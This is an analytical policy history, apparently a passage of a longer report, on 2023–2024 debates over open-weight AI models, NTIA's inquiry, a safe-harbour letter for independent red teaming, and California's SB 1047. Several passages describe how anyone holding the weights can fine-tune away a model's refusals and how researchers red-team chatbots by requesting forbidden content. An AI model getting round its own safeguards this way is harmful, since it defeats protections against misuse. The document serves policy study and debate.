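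Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz reacted very differently to Biden's AI order, which told the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that ran the inquiry, said in its notice that the order recognised the importance of maximising the benefits of open models while managing their risks. Mozilla's Surman and his co-author welcomed this as a way to develop "nuanced, well-informed approaches". They also liked the order's attention to competition and present harms. Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that large companies had shaped the rules in their own favour.

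Horowitz had some reason for suspicion, since Microsoft had told Congress it supported licences from an independent government body, and Sam Altman also favoured rules for companies working on powerful models. But this part of the order asked for evidence about open weights and did not restrict them. When the inquiry ended in July 2024, the White House saw no need for limits at that point, according to *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI* (O'Brien, 2024). Mozilla had judged this part of the order more accurately than the investors had.

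Neither letter fully explains that result. In *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg from the investment firm discussed why American policy had become friendlier to open source, and named China's rapid progress as one of the causes.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

The AI-risk camp's main reply to the openness camp is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Seger and colleagues wrote that developers have no "undo" function if an open model they release turns out to cause serious harm.

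Suppose a company discovers that its model will explain how to make a dangerous virus. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can block such requests, close the accounts of people who make them, or withdraw the model. If the company has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it cannot stop someone who wants to make the virus from using the old one.

Safeguards built into an open model do not solve this. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Fortune (2023) raised this objection in July after Meta and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Meta could consider the risks before releasing a model, but could not prevent someone from removing its guardrails afterwards. Safety tests are also less reliable for open models, because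 a tester can examine the model a company plans to release but not every version that other people will make from it.

Mozilla's signatories did not address this difference. Their reply that people abuse closed models too is correct, but a developer has more ways to stop abuse of a closed model once it starts. The reply is stronger when a company loses control of weights it never meant to publish, as happened when LLaMA leaked. A developer that decides against publishing a dangerous model therefore also has to protect it from theft.

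Defenders of openness can answer that a monopoly is also hard to reverse. Surman and colleagues recalled that Microsoft nearly monopolised web browsers in the late 1990s, before Mozilla created Firefox to compete with it. The story is a good argument for open source, but it also shows that people can sometimes end a company's dominance of a market, whereas they cannot retrieve a file from everyone who has copied it.

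Because a release is irreversible and a withheld model can still be published later, there is a strong reason to delay releasing a model that may be extremely dangerous. Seger and colleagues expected that some withheld models would become safe to release as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved. But researchers and small companies cannot use the model in the meantime, and the developer may never publish it. For a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, these drawbacks could easily outweigh the benefit of waiting. The letters of 2024 turned to how to measure that added danger.

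Experts still disagreed in 2026 about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, responding to a new letter in favour of open weights that July, wrote that wide access seemed "at least as likely" to help attackers more, Fortune (2026) reported.

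## The 2024 letters on open weights and on access for outside testers

The Joint Statement's signatories had not explained how to tell whether a model was too dangerous to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), published on 27 February 2024, proposed judging this by a model's marginal risk, measured by comparing the model with existing tools such as web search and closed models. Several of the paper's 25 authors had publicly defended openness, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Joelle Pineau of Meta. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had both signed FAccT's statement on present harms, were also co-authors.

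### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to defend against it. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. The researchers applied these steps to seven published studies to see how complete earlier research was. One was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which criminals send scam emails tailored to each victim.

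| Step | What the analyst has to establish | What the phishing study provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and have a language model write the emails |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm people already do without open models | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the overall damage |
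| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents or limits the harm | Missing: little on how well email services and operating systems stop such scams |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | Missing: nothing on whether open models help criminals get past those defences |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond to the added risk | Partial: some AI-based defences, but no analysis of whether anyone needs them |
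| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Missing: no discussion of what follows if existing defences hold |

Showing that a language model can write a convincing scam email is therefore not enough to show marginal risk. People could already write such emails easily, and a spam filter may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. A researcher could test for marginal risk by sending emails written by people, a closed model and an open model through the same filters, and comparing how many get through and how many recipients they fool.

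Only one of the seven studies covered every step, a study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Four had no evidence on the fourth step, including the paper by Seger and colleagues that argued for limits on open release. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the paper gave no evidence of open models contributing to malware attacks and did not compare them with closed models or the internet. This is a fair criticism of the paper's claims about cybersecurity, but Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about models that nobody had built yet, which could not have a record of attacks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

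"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also made preliminary assessments of two threats. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. It found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for those without technical skill, and many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Recalling the models was no longer feasible, so the paper recommended cracking down on versions adapted for this purpose and on the distribution of the images. The second result makes the method more credible, because supporters of openness used it to reach a conclusion they would not have liked.

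Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials. These arguments depend on what models could do at the time. Kapoor and colleagues said that a model able to explain how to cause a novel pandemic would increase the marginal risk, and complained that earlier research had not examined whether someone could train existing models to do that.

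### What a low marginal risk in 2024 says about later models

A finding of low marginal risk for one model is weak evidence about the next. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged this for software flaws, where their result assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They also acknowledged that their method cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. They left out scenarios in which AI takes control from people, calling them speculative, so a finding of low marginal risk cannot answer the AI-risk camp's greatest fear.

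The comparison with existing tools creates another problem. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes one of the existing tools, and the next model only has to look safe compared with it. Ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each new model with the tools available in a fixed year, which the method permits because Kapoor and colleagues allowed baselines other than the current state of the world.

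The objection has become more pressing as models have improved since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated their analysis of software flaws by giving ChatGPT and Llama 2 a short piece of faulty code, and both found the error. By 2026 the best open models still trailed the best closed ones but were far more capable than Llama 2. The judgement that open models added little danger in cybersecurity therefore needs fresh evidence before it can be applied to current models.

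Stronger open models do not necessarily mean that the marginal risk is now high, because defenders have better tools too. The risk also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. A long delay gives defenders time to use a stronger closed model to fix flaws before criminals can download something similar. If the delay is short, defenders have less time, but the open model adds less to what a criminal could already do with a closed one. The criminal would still gain privacy, since no company can watch what someone does with a downloaded model.

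### The letter to Gina Raimondo

Within a month, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, took the idea of marginal risk to the government. Their letter of 25 March to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), responded to the inquiry into open weights that Biden had ordered. It was signed by 23 organisations, including the free-market R Street Institute and civil rights groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, and by 24 academics, including Bruce Schneier.

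The signatories made three main points:

1. Open models have large benefits for competition, research, civil rights and security, and policy should expand them.
2. The government should base its policy on clear evidence of marginal risk. Someone worried about disinformation from open models, for example, should compare them with closed image generators and Photoshop.
3. Where openness does increase a risk, enforcing specific laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade, would probably work better than broad limits on publishing weights.

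They added, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial." Their position is more useful to an official than the Joint Statement because it specifies what evidence would justify a restriction. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. That is reasonable for harms society can repair but risky for irreparable ones, because clear evidence might not appear until the disaster has happened.

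Eight of the 24 academics had co-written the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, as had Kevin Bankston of CDT, one of the letter's two contacts, so the letter was not independent support for the paper. In the announcement by Mozilla (2024), Bankston said that the benefits of open models over closed ones were "rather clear", while the added risks were not. The paper he co-wrote was more careful about the benefits, describing the economic ones as theoretical and their size as "largely undocumented". Officials who demand evidence of the marginal risk of open models should also demand evidence of their marginal benefit.

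The signatories were especially worried that the Commerce Department would impose export controls on AI models. They warned that such controls might be unconstitutional, because American courts had treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech. It is uncertain whether the comparison holds. One of the two rulings they cited had since been withdrawn. In the other, the court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and they cannot do that with model weights, which are unreadable.

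### The government's advice to monitor open weights

NTIA, the Commerce agency that ran the inquiry, received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report adopted marginal risk as its standard. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate, and advised the government to monitor the risks instead. NTIA said it had based its findings largely on the comments and on meetings with experts. This is good evidence that the consultation as a whole shaped the report, but it does not show what difference the letter from Mozilla and CDT made.

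NTIA's *Recommendations* say the government should collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if a model crossed one. Possible actions ranged from better spam filters to licences or a ban on publishing certain weights. The openness camp avoided immediate restrictions, but the government promised people worried about future models that it would keep monitoring and could impose restrictions later.

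The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to help someone make a dangerous virus in January, and an open model can do the same by December. Officials have eleven months to notice, agree on a limit and enforce it. If they need eighteen, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability before the limit takes effect. Officials would have to measure the delay separately for each dangerous ability, because an open model can trail on average and still catch up early in biology or hacking.

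NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. It said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its advice relied on expertise that officials still had to build. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, measuring their marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", so citing the report as a verdict on the open models of 2026 goes beyond its stated scope.

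Deciding which models to watch was also hard. Biden's order had covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. By the time NTIA reported, Meta had published an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The March letter's signatories had asked the government not to judge risk solely by the computing power used in training. NTIA partly agreed. It considered such figures useful for a first selection but wanted officials to examine what a model could do.

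### The request for a legal safe harbour

Because open models tend to catch up with closed ones, NTIA treated the abilities of closed models as an early warning and wanted independent researchers to have access to some of those models. On 5 March, researchers had already asked the companies for better access in an open letter and an accompanying paper. The paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), explained why outsiders found it hard to test these products. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and a safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do so in good faith and follow agreed rules.

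To test whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for them. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, though criminals can ignore the terms. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues reported that the uncertainty led researchers to study milder problems, or to share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. Some companies ran access programmes for outsiders, but they chose who could join, and researchers suspected them of favouring people with connections.

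The letter asked companies for two voluntary commitments. The first was not to sue researchers who tested a model in good faith and disclosed its flaws responsibly. The second was to protect such researchers from losing their accounts. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's suggestion that independent reviewers, not the companies, should assess researchers' applications. In the blog post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, eight of the paper's 23 authors admitted that telling honest testers from criminals posing as them was a challenge, but thought independent third parties could handle it.

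More than 150 people had signed when Mearian reported on the letter for Computerworld, and the total later passed 350, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Signatories included executives from Hugging Face and Mozilla, as well as Subhabrata Majumdar, president of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a group that works on flaws and harms in AI systems. ARVA hoped that voluntary protections would help companies learn to turn reports of harmful flaws into improvements and lead to deeper change.

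People who disagreed about AI could sign the safe-harbour letter because they faced the same obstacle. A researcher studying racist images and one studying biological weapons both have to request things that the terms of service forbid, and both can lose their accounts. Neither had to accept that the other's risk was more urgent, or take a position on whether companies should publish their weights. Longpre and colleagues listed dangers from bias and copyright infringement to weapons of mass destruction, and cited work by Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement. Unlike that statement, the letter made a specific request, though one that served many purposes.

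The letter also left out what each group wanted most. It concerned products already on sale, whereas many in the AI-risk camp want models tested before release. The openness camp considers protected access to a chatbot a poor substitute for the model itself, and Longpre and colleagues agreed that rigorous testing often requires looking inside the model. The AI ethics camp had called for legal duties, but the letter asked for a voluntary promise.

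The letter's organisers reported that OpenAI responded to a draft of their proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Other companies did less. In July 2023 leading developers had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists concluded almost a year later that few had done so. Stanford HAI later published an assessment that found that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. People who had written the letter produced the assessment, so they had a stake in its findings, but readers can check them against the companies' published terms.

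## SB 1047 and the letters from researchers and open-source organisations

While NTIA was studying open weights for the federal government, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, a bill to set binding rules for companies that train frontier models, on 7 February 2024. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the non-profit behind the extinction statement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The state senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and most of the public argument came afterwards. The text changed every few weeks, so each of the critics' claims has to be compared with the draft current at the time.

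### What the bill required

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to developers of a "covered model". The final text defined this as a model that took more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June that no existing system exceeded both limits.

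Developers had to guard against "critical harms". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a serious crime that a model commits with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar severity. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which put the idea of marginal risk into legal language.

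Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, which explained how the developer would test the model and when it would shut it down, and publish a version without trade secrets.

Under the bill, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

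The bill did not require a licence to train a model. It allowed the attorney general to sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages.

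### From April to August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last amendment to 22 August. The table compares the draft the California Legislature printed on 16 April with the version the Assembly committee considered on 18 June and the final text, which both houses had passed by 29 August.

| Subject | 16 April | 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 calculations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Same as June |
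| Exemption from most duties | For developers who could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability | None | None |
| Shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone else the responsible developer | No amount | At least 3 × 10^25 calculations | At least 3 × 10^25 calculations, costing more than $10 million |
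| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |

The April draft was milder than its predecessor, which had required developers to decide before training whether they could declare a model safe. From mid-April, they could choose whether to seek an exemption by declaring a model safe. The committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model had the same duties, but by then the $100 million limit meant far fewer developers would be covered. Legislators also dropped a requirement that company officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and replaced a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board and new duties for an existing state agency.

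Some opponents did not keep up with changes to the bill. In August, CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, was still telling readers that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, months after that requirement was removed.

### The objectors

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 other companies, universities and research bodies, objected in May in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It cited the 2023 Joint Statement as evidence that openness makes technology safer, and said the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". The alliance wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of models. It asked them, if they kept the bill's structure, to make the exemption achievable, limit developers' duties to models they control, and add exceptions for open source.

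Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the best-known objection on 6 August. *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, damage open source through a "kill switch", and deal "a death knell to academic AI". TIME reported that Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill, had funded Li's start-up. Fortune's note about Li did not mention the company. Her arguments should be judged on the text, but readers should have been told about that interest.

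In the same week, researchers and students from seven University of California campuses issued a statement opposing the bill, together with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber quoted their view that the bill would do broad damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". They feared that companies would release fewer open models, called risk forecasting unscientific, and considered the "near-term carve outs" for open weights insufficient.

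Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August to ask for changes to the bill. They supported his aims and praised his plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to "pursue alternatives", which in practice meant a veto, because the bill might harm open source.

An online letter titled *Open Letter* asked for one outright. It accepted "thoughtful regulation" in principle but named no provision of the bill that needed to change. The site lists 228 signatories, but four people appear twice, so there are 224. Three of the four worked for one AI company, Kindo, whose six signatories account for nine of the entries. The page's last update is dated 16 September 2023, almost five months before Wiener introduced the bill, so the year should presumably be 2024. Twelve of the personal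 messages below the list are unedited placeholder text.

These faults do not invalidate the other signatures. Yann LeCun signed, as did the well-known Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Surya Ganguli, who had supported LAION's petition, also signed. But most signatories came from start-ups, investment firms and technology companies, so the list is a poor measure of academic opinion.

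### The "kill switch"

The AI Alliance had good reason to worry about the shutdown requirement in the April draft. The draft defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". This was not limited to the developer's own computers, though legislators may have intended that. The alliance asked how a developer could shut down an open model on other people's machines. Meta's Llama 3, for example, already had more than a million downloads and over 600 derivatives on Hugging Face. It was too small for the bill to cover, but a larger successor would have posed the same problem. Developers could avoid the duty through the exemption, but the alliance thought few would ever qualify.

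By 18 June legislators had limited the kill-switch requirement for derivatives, which included unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Li's claim about open source was already out of date when Fortune published it seven weeks later, as Gary Marcus told her in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*. The bill's final text put the same limit on the original model. Brookings listed opponents' account of the kill switch's scope among their four significant misrepresentations of the bill.

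Li also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might delete. The April and June drafts let a court order the deletion of a model and its weights, but only against whoever had broken the law, and only after harm or an imminent threat to the public. The final text did not mention deletion. It kept one shutdown rule that could affect other people, which required anyone running a large computing cluster to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

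The amendment removed a safeguard that could not work for open models, so the bill's protection against a dangerous open model depended on what the developer did before releasing it.

### Responsibility for other people's changes

Under the April version of SB 1047, the original developer was responsible for any derivative of its model, however much someone else had changed it. Only an entirely independent model did not count as a derivative. The developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using a derivative to cause a critical harm. A model also counted as hazardous if its dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data). The AI Alliance objected that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything".

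The June amendment transferred responsibility for a model to whoever did enough fine-tuning, and the final text added a minimum cost of $10 million. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10^25 needed to become the new developer would cost $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference at first. Once computing power cost less than a third as much, the minimum would have protected people who modify models by keeping the rule from covering cheaper and cheaper projects.

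The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes. Before publishing a covered model, for example, a company would have had to test for the possibility that a criminal group could remove its safeguards for $50,000, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Li was thus partly right that the original developer could be liable when someone else misused a model, but she did not mention how narrow this liability was. The bill did not require developers to predict every possible use.

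*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* set out four conditions that all had to hold before a developer would owe damages:

1. The model caused or materially enabled a critical harm.
2. It exceeded both the cost and the computing limits.
3. The culprit could not have done the same with a search engine, a weaker model or public information.
4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

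The bill's final definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 calculations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, which is what most people do and what the criminals in the example did. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake. A court might still have held the developer responsible on the ground that the original model had enabled the harm, but the ambiguity supports the critics who called the bill unclear.

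Mozilla and its partners compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a ransom note falls far short of a critical harm and a word processor does not help a criminal plan the crime. Their question about what "reasonable assurance" meant was stronger, since the bill described it only as less than full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced the term with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

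Ganguli urged Newsom to regulate particular applications and leave developers free to release open models. The academics who supported the bill asked what the "application" would be when a criminal used a model to inflict massive damage. They wanted those best placed to prevent the harm to bear its cost, and a criminal could hardly pay for $500 million of damage. Their argument is persuasive for a company that runs its own model and can stop misuse, but the only sure way for a company that wants to release weights to avoid liability is not to publish them.

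The supporters agreed that the bill would discourage some open releases, writing that developers would have a reason to withhold weights "where the risks are real and unreasonable". The two sides disagreed about whether it would discourage mainly dangerous releases or frighten companies into withholding harmless models too. The bill's text isn't enough to settle this, because the answer depends on how cautious company lawyers would have been.

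### Academic research

No university was spending $100 million to train a model, and Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the limit. She worried about the bill's effect if governments later gave universities enough money to catch up with industry. A public project as large as LAION's proposed centre might have exceeded both limits, but the bill defined developers as nongovernmental persons and organisations, so it would probably have exempted a government laboratory.

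The April draft was riskier for universities because it had no minimum cost and covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 calculations in 2024. As methods improved, a university might have reached that level with a much cheaper model. The final text removed this risk. Mozilla and its partners still predicted that start-ups and academic institutions would soon pass the computing limit, but they overlooked the $100 million minimum cost. If the price of computing fell, a model could use far more than 10^26 calculations and still cost too little for the bill to cover it.

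The bill could also have harmed universities indirectly, because many researchers study models that companies have paid for and published. Siddhartha Jain, a scientist at Nvidia who signed the veto letter, wrote that the bill would make it "far too risky" for large organisations to publish weights. Gonzalez added in the *Open Letter* that AI safety research itself needs open models. This is the strongest version of the academic objection, and the amendments weakened but did not remove it. Researchers would have kept every model already published, and companies could have gone on publishing those that cost less than $100 million. But researchers might have lost access to the weights of the most powerful future models, which safety researchers most need to examine.

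Li called for more public investment in AI research but did not mention CalCompute, the proposed computing cluster that Mozilla and its partners had applauded. The cluster could have given academics some of the computing power they lacked, but the final bill only required a consortium to submit a plan for it to the legislature by January 2026, and only if the legislature funded the work. CalCompute was therefore too uncertain to make up for a loss of open models. That loss was also uncertain, so talk of a death knell was not justified.

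### How much science the law needed

The University of California researchers called risk forecasting unscientific, which was a good argument against the earliest drafts. Under those drafts, developers had to judge before training whether a model would have a hazardous capability, and nobody can reliably predict that. After June, the bill still required developers to write their safety protocol before training, but they would judge the danger by testing the finished model.

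Such tests were immature in 2024, and a developer can miss an ability that a determined user later finds. This justifies treating a good result with caution, but it is a poor reason not to test. The supporting academics noted that leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits for severe risks and check their models against them. They thought this was very good but said, in effect, that it "should not be optional", since a company that takes precautions can lose ground to one that does not. The opponents' prediction of broad economic damage was also a forecast, and the excerpts CalChamber published contain no evidence for it.

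Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, argued that companies would copy one another's precautions to protect themselves in court, and nobody would try anything better. The final text gave him some support, because judges could consider how the quality of a developer's protocol compared with that of its competitors' protocols. But they could also consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Supporters expected liability to encourage companies to look for better methods, because the bill didn't prescribe one, though neither side had evidence from the field of AI.

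The researchers' complaint about "carve outs" was partly accurate, because the final bill did not exempt open weights. It only limited the duties that a developer could not fulfil after release. But a full exemption would have let a company avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing it.

### "Remarkably light-touch"

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 7 August, the day after Li's article. In the letter, which TIME published first, they called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks and the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that developers would not need a licence or permission to train a model and would assess their own risks. They also argued that Europe and China had stricter rules.

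Their description of the text was accurate, but "light-touch" is a judgement, and the final version was stricter in one way because annual outside audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028. Their remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than potentially catastrophic AI systems proves little, because the number of rules does not show how much they cost or how well they work. A better argument was that large companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required, so complying should not have cost them much more if those promises were sincere.

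Bengio followed with an article in Fortune (2024) on 15 August, calling the bill "positive and reasonable". The longer academic letter appeared in the first week of September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). About 80 people signed it, including Russell and several colleagues from Berkeley, so the university had prominent researchers on both sides. Lessig's support is notable because he founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing work freely. The signatories said they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", and they agreed with Li that the bill did not deal with every harm. Li had complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes, which was true, but California could pass other laws against those.

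### What the critics won

The amendments to SB 1047 are better evidence of influence than anything in the 2023 letters, because Wiener, the bill's author, confirmed why he made some of them. In a July interview cited by TIME, he said he had already amended the bill in response to criticism from the open-source community. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that his examples were the $10 million limit on fine-tuning and the words "controlled by the developer". In May, the AI Alliance had asked for a limit based on control, and the June draft included a version of it. However, Wiener credited the community rather than the alliance, and other opponents were pressing him at the same time.

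Legislators also met some of the requests in the August letter from Mozilla and its partners, removing "reasonable assurance" from the bill within weeks. The three organisations had also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI, but the final text had no definition. According to Brookings, legislators changed parts of the bill to accommodate opposition based on misconceptions.

These concessions did not persuade the organisations. The AI Alliance supported a veto in a second statement and wrote that its concerns from May "remain". Legislators had removed the exemption it called impracticable and the duty of developers to shut down other people's copies of their models. But they had not added the open-source exceptions it wanted, and developers still had some responsibility for what others did with their models.

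Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but objected that the new board would oversee the computing limits without any legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. This was only partly right, because the bill required the state agency to revise the limits every year from 2027 to reflect scientific developments and apply to models posing a significant risk. It did not require the agency to raise them when models proved harmless, and the board had to approve each revision. But the agency could not lower the $100 million limit, so that limit would have continued to protect most of the start-ups and researchers on whose behalf Mozilla objected.

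## Company, investor and congressional letters, and the veto of SB 1047

Technology companies and investors also lobbied against SB 1047. They used some of the openness camp's arguments but wrote at least as much about legal liability and cost. Several wanted the federal government, rather than California, to regulate frontier models.

Meta wrote to Wiener in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent a 14-page letter on 2 August, and OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby, asked Newsom to veto it the next day. On 27 August, eight groups, including NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the same request in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

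| Sender | Openness | Liability and cost | Federal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The bill puts "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" | Developers would have to meet testing standards that do not exist | No argument reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The bill favours closed models | Start-ups would face new penalties and need expensive lawyers | The bill interferes with trade between states |
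| OpenAI | Federal authorities should decide the balance between open and closed models | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California | Federal agencies should handle national security |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Open models help small firms compete, and access to weights helps people find flaws | Developers might find the requirements impossible to meet | The bill duplicates federal work |
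| R Street Institute and seven others | Openness has helped California's technology industry succeed | Developers would not know which models the bill covered | None |

Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

There were fewer independent objections than the number of letters suggests. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* predicted "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". The venture capital association NVCA (2024) later used the same sentence in its letter of 6 August.

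### Start-ups and the threat of jail

SB 1047's $100 million limit applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz called the limit "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but investors' money also pays for staff and other models. A start-up that spends $100 million training one model can probably afford to test it.

The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 calculations, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but the bill applied that limit only to fine-tuning a model it already covered. Meta had trained Llama from scratch, so the relevant limit was 10^26. The firm's warning about growth was stronger. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, a rate at which training runs would go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 calculations in about ten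 months. The bill would soon have covered more models, though the cost limit would still have excluded most start-ups.

More than 130 founders signed a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator. They claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", The Markup reported. The draft at the time still required developers to certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury. But Andreessen Horowitz itself acknowledged that perjury in California requires "willfulness" and knowledge of the facts, so an honest developer who overlooked a danger would not have committed perjury. The firm more reasonably objected that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

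Some business groups kept raising objections that the amendments had addressed. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of liability "regardless of culpability", although the amended bill would not have held a developer liable if it had taken reasonable care.

### Open models and federal authority

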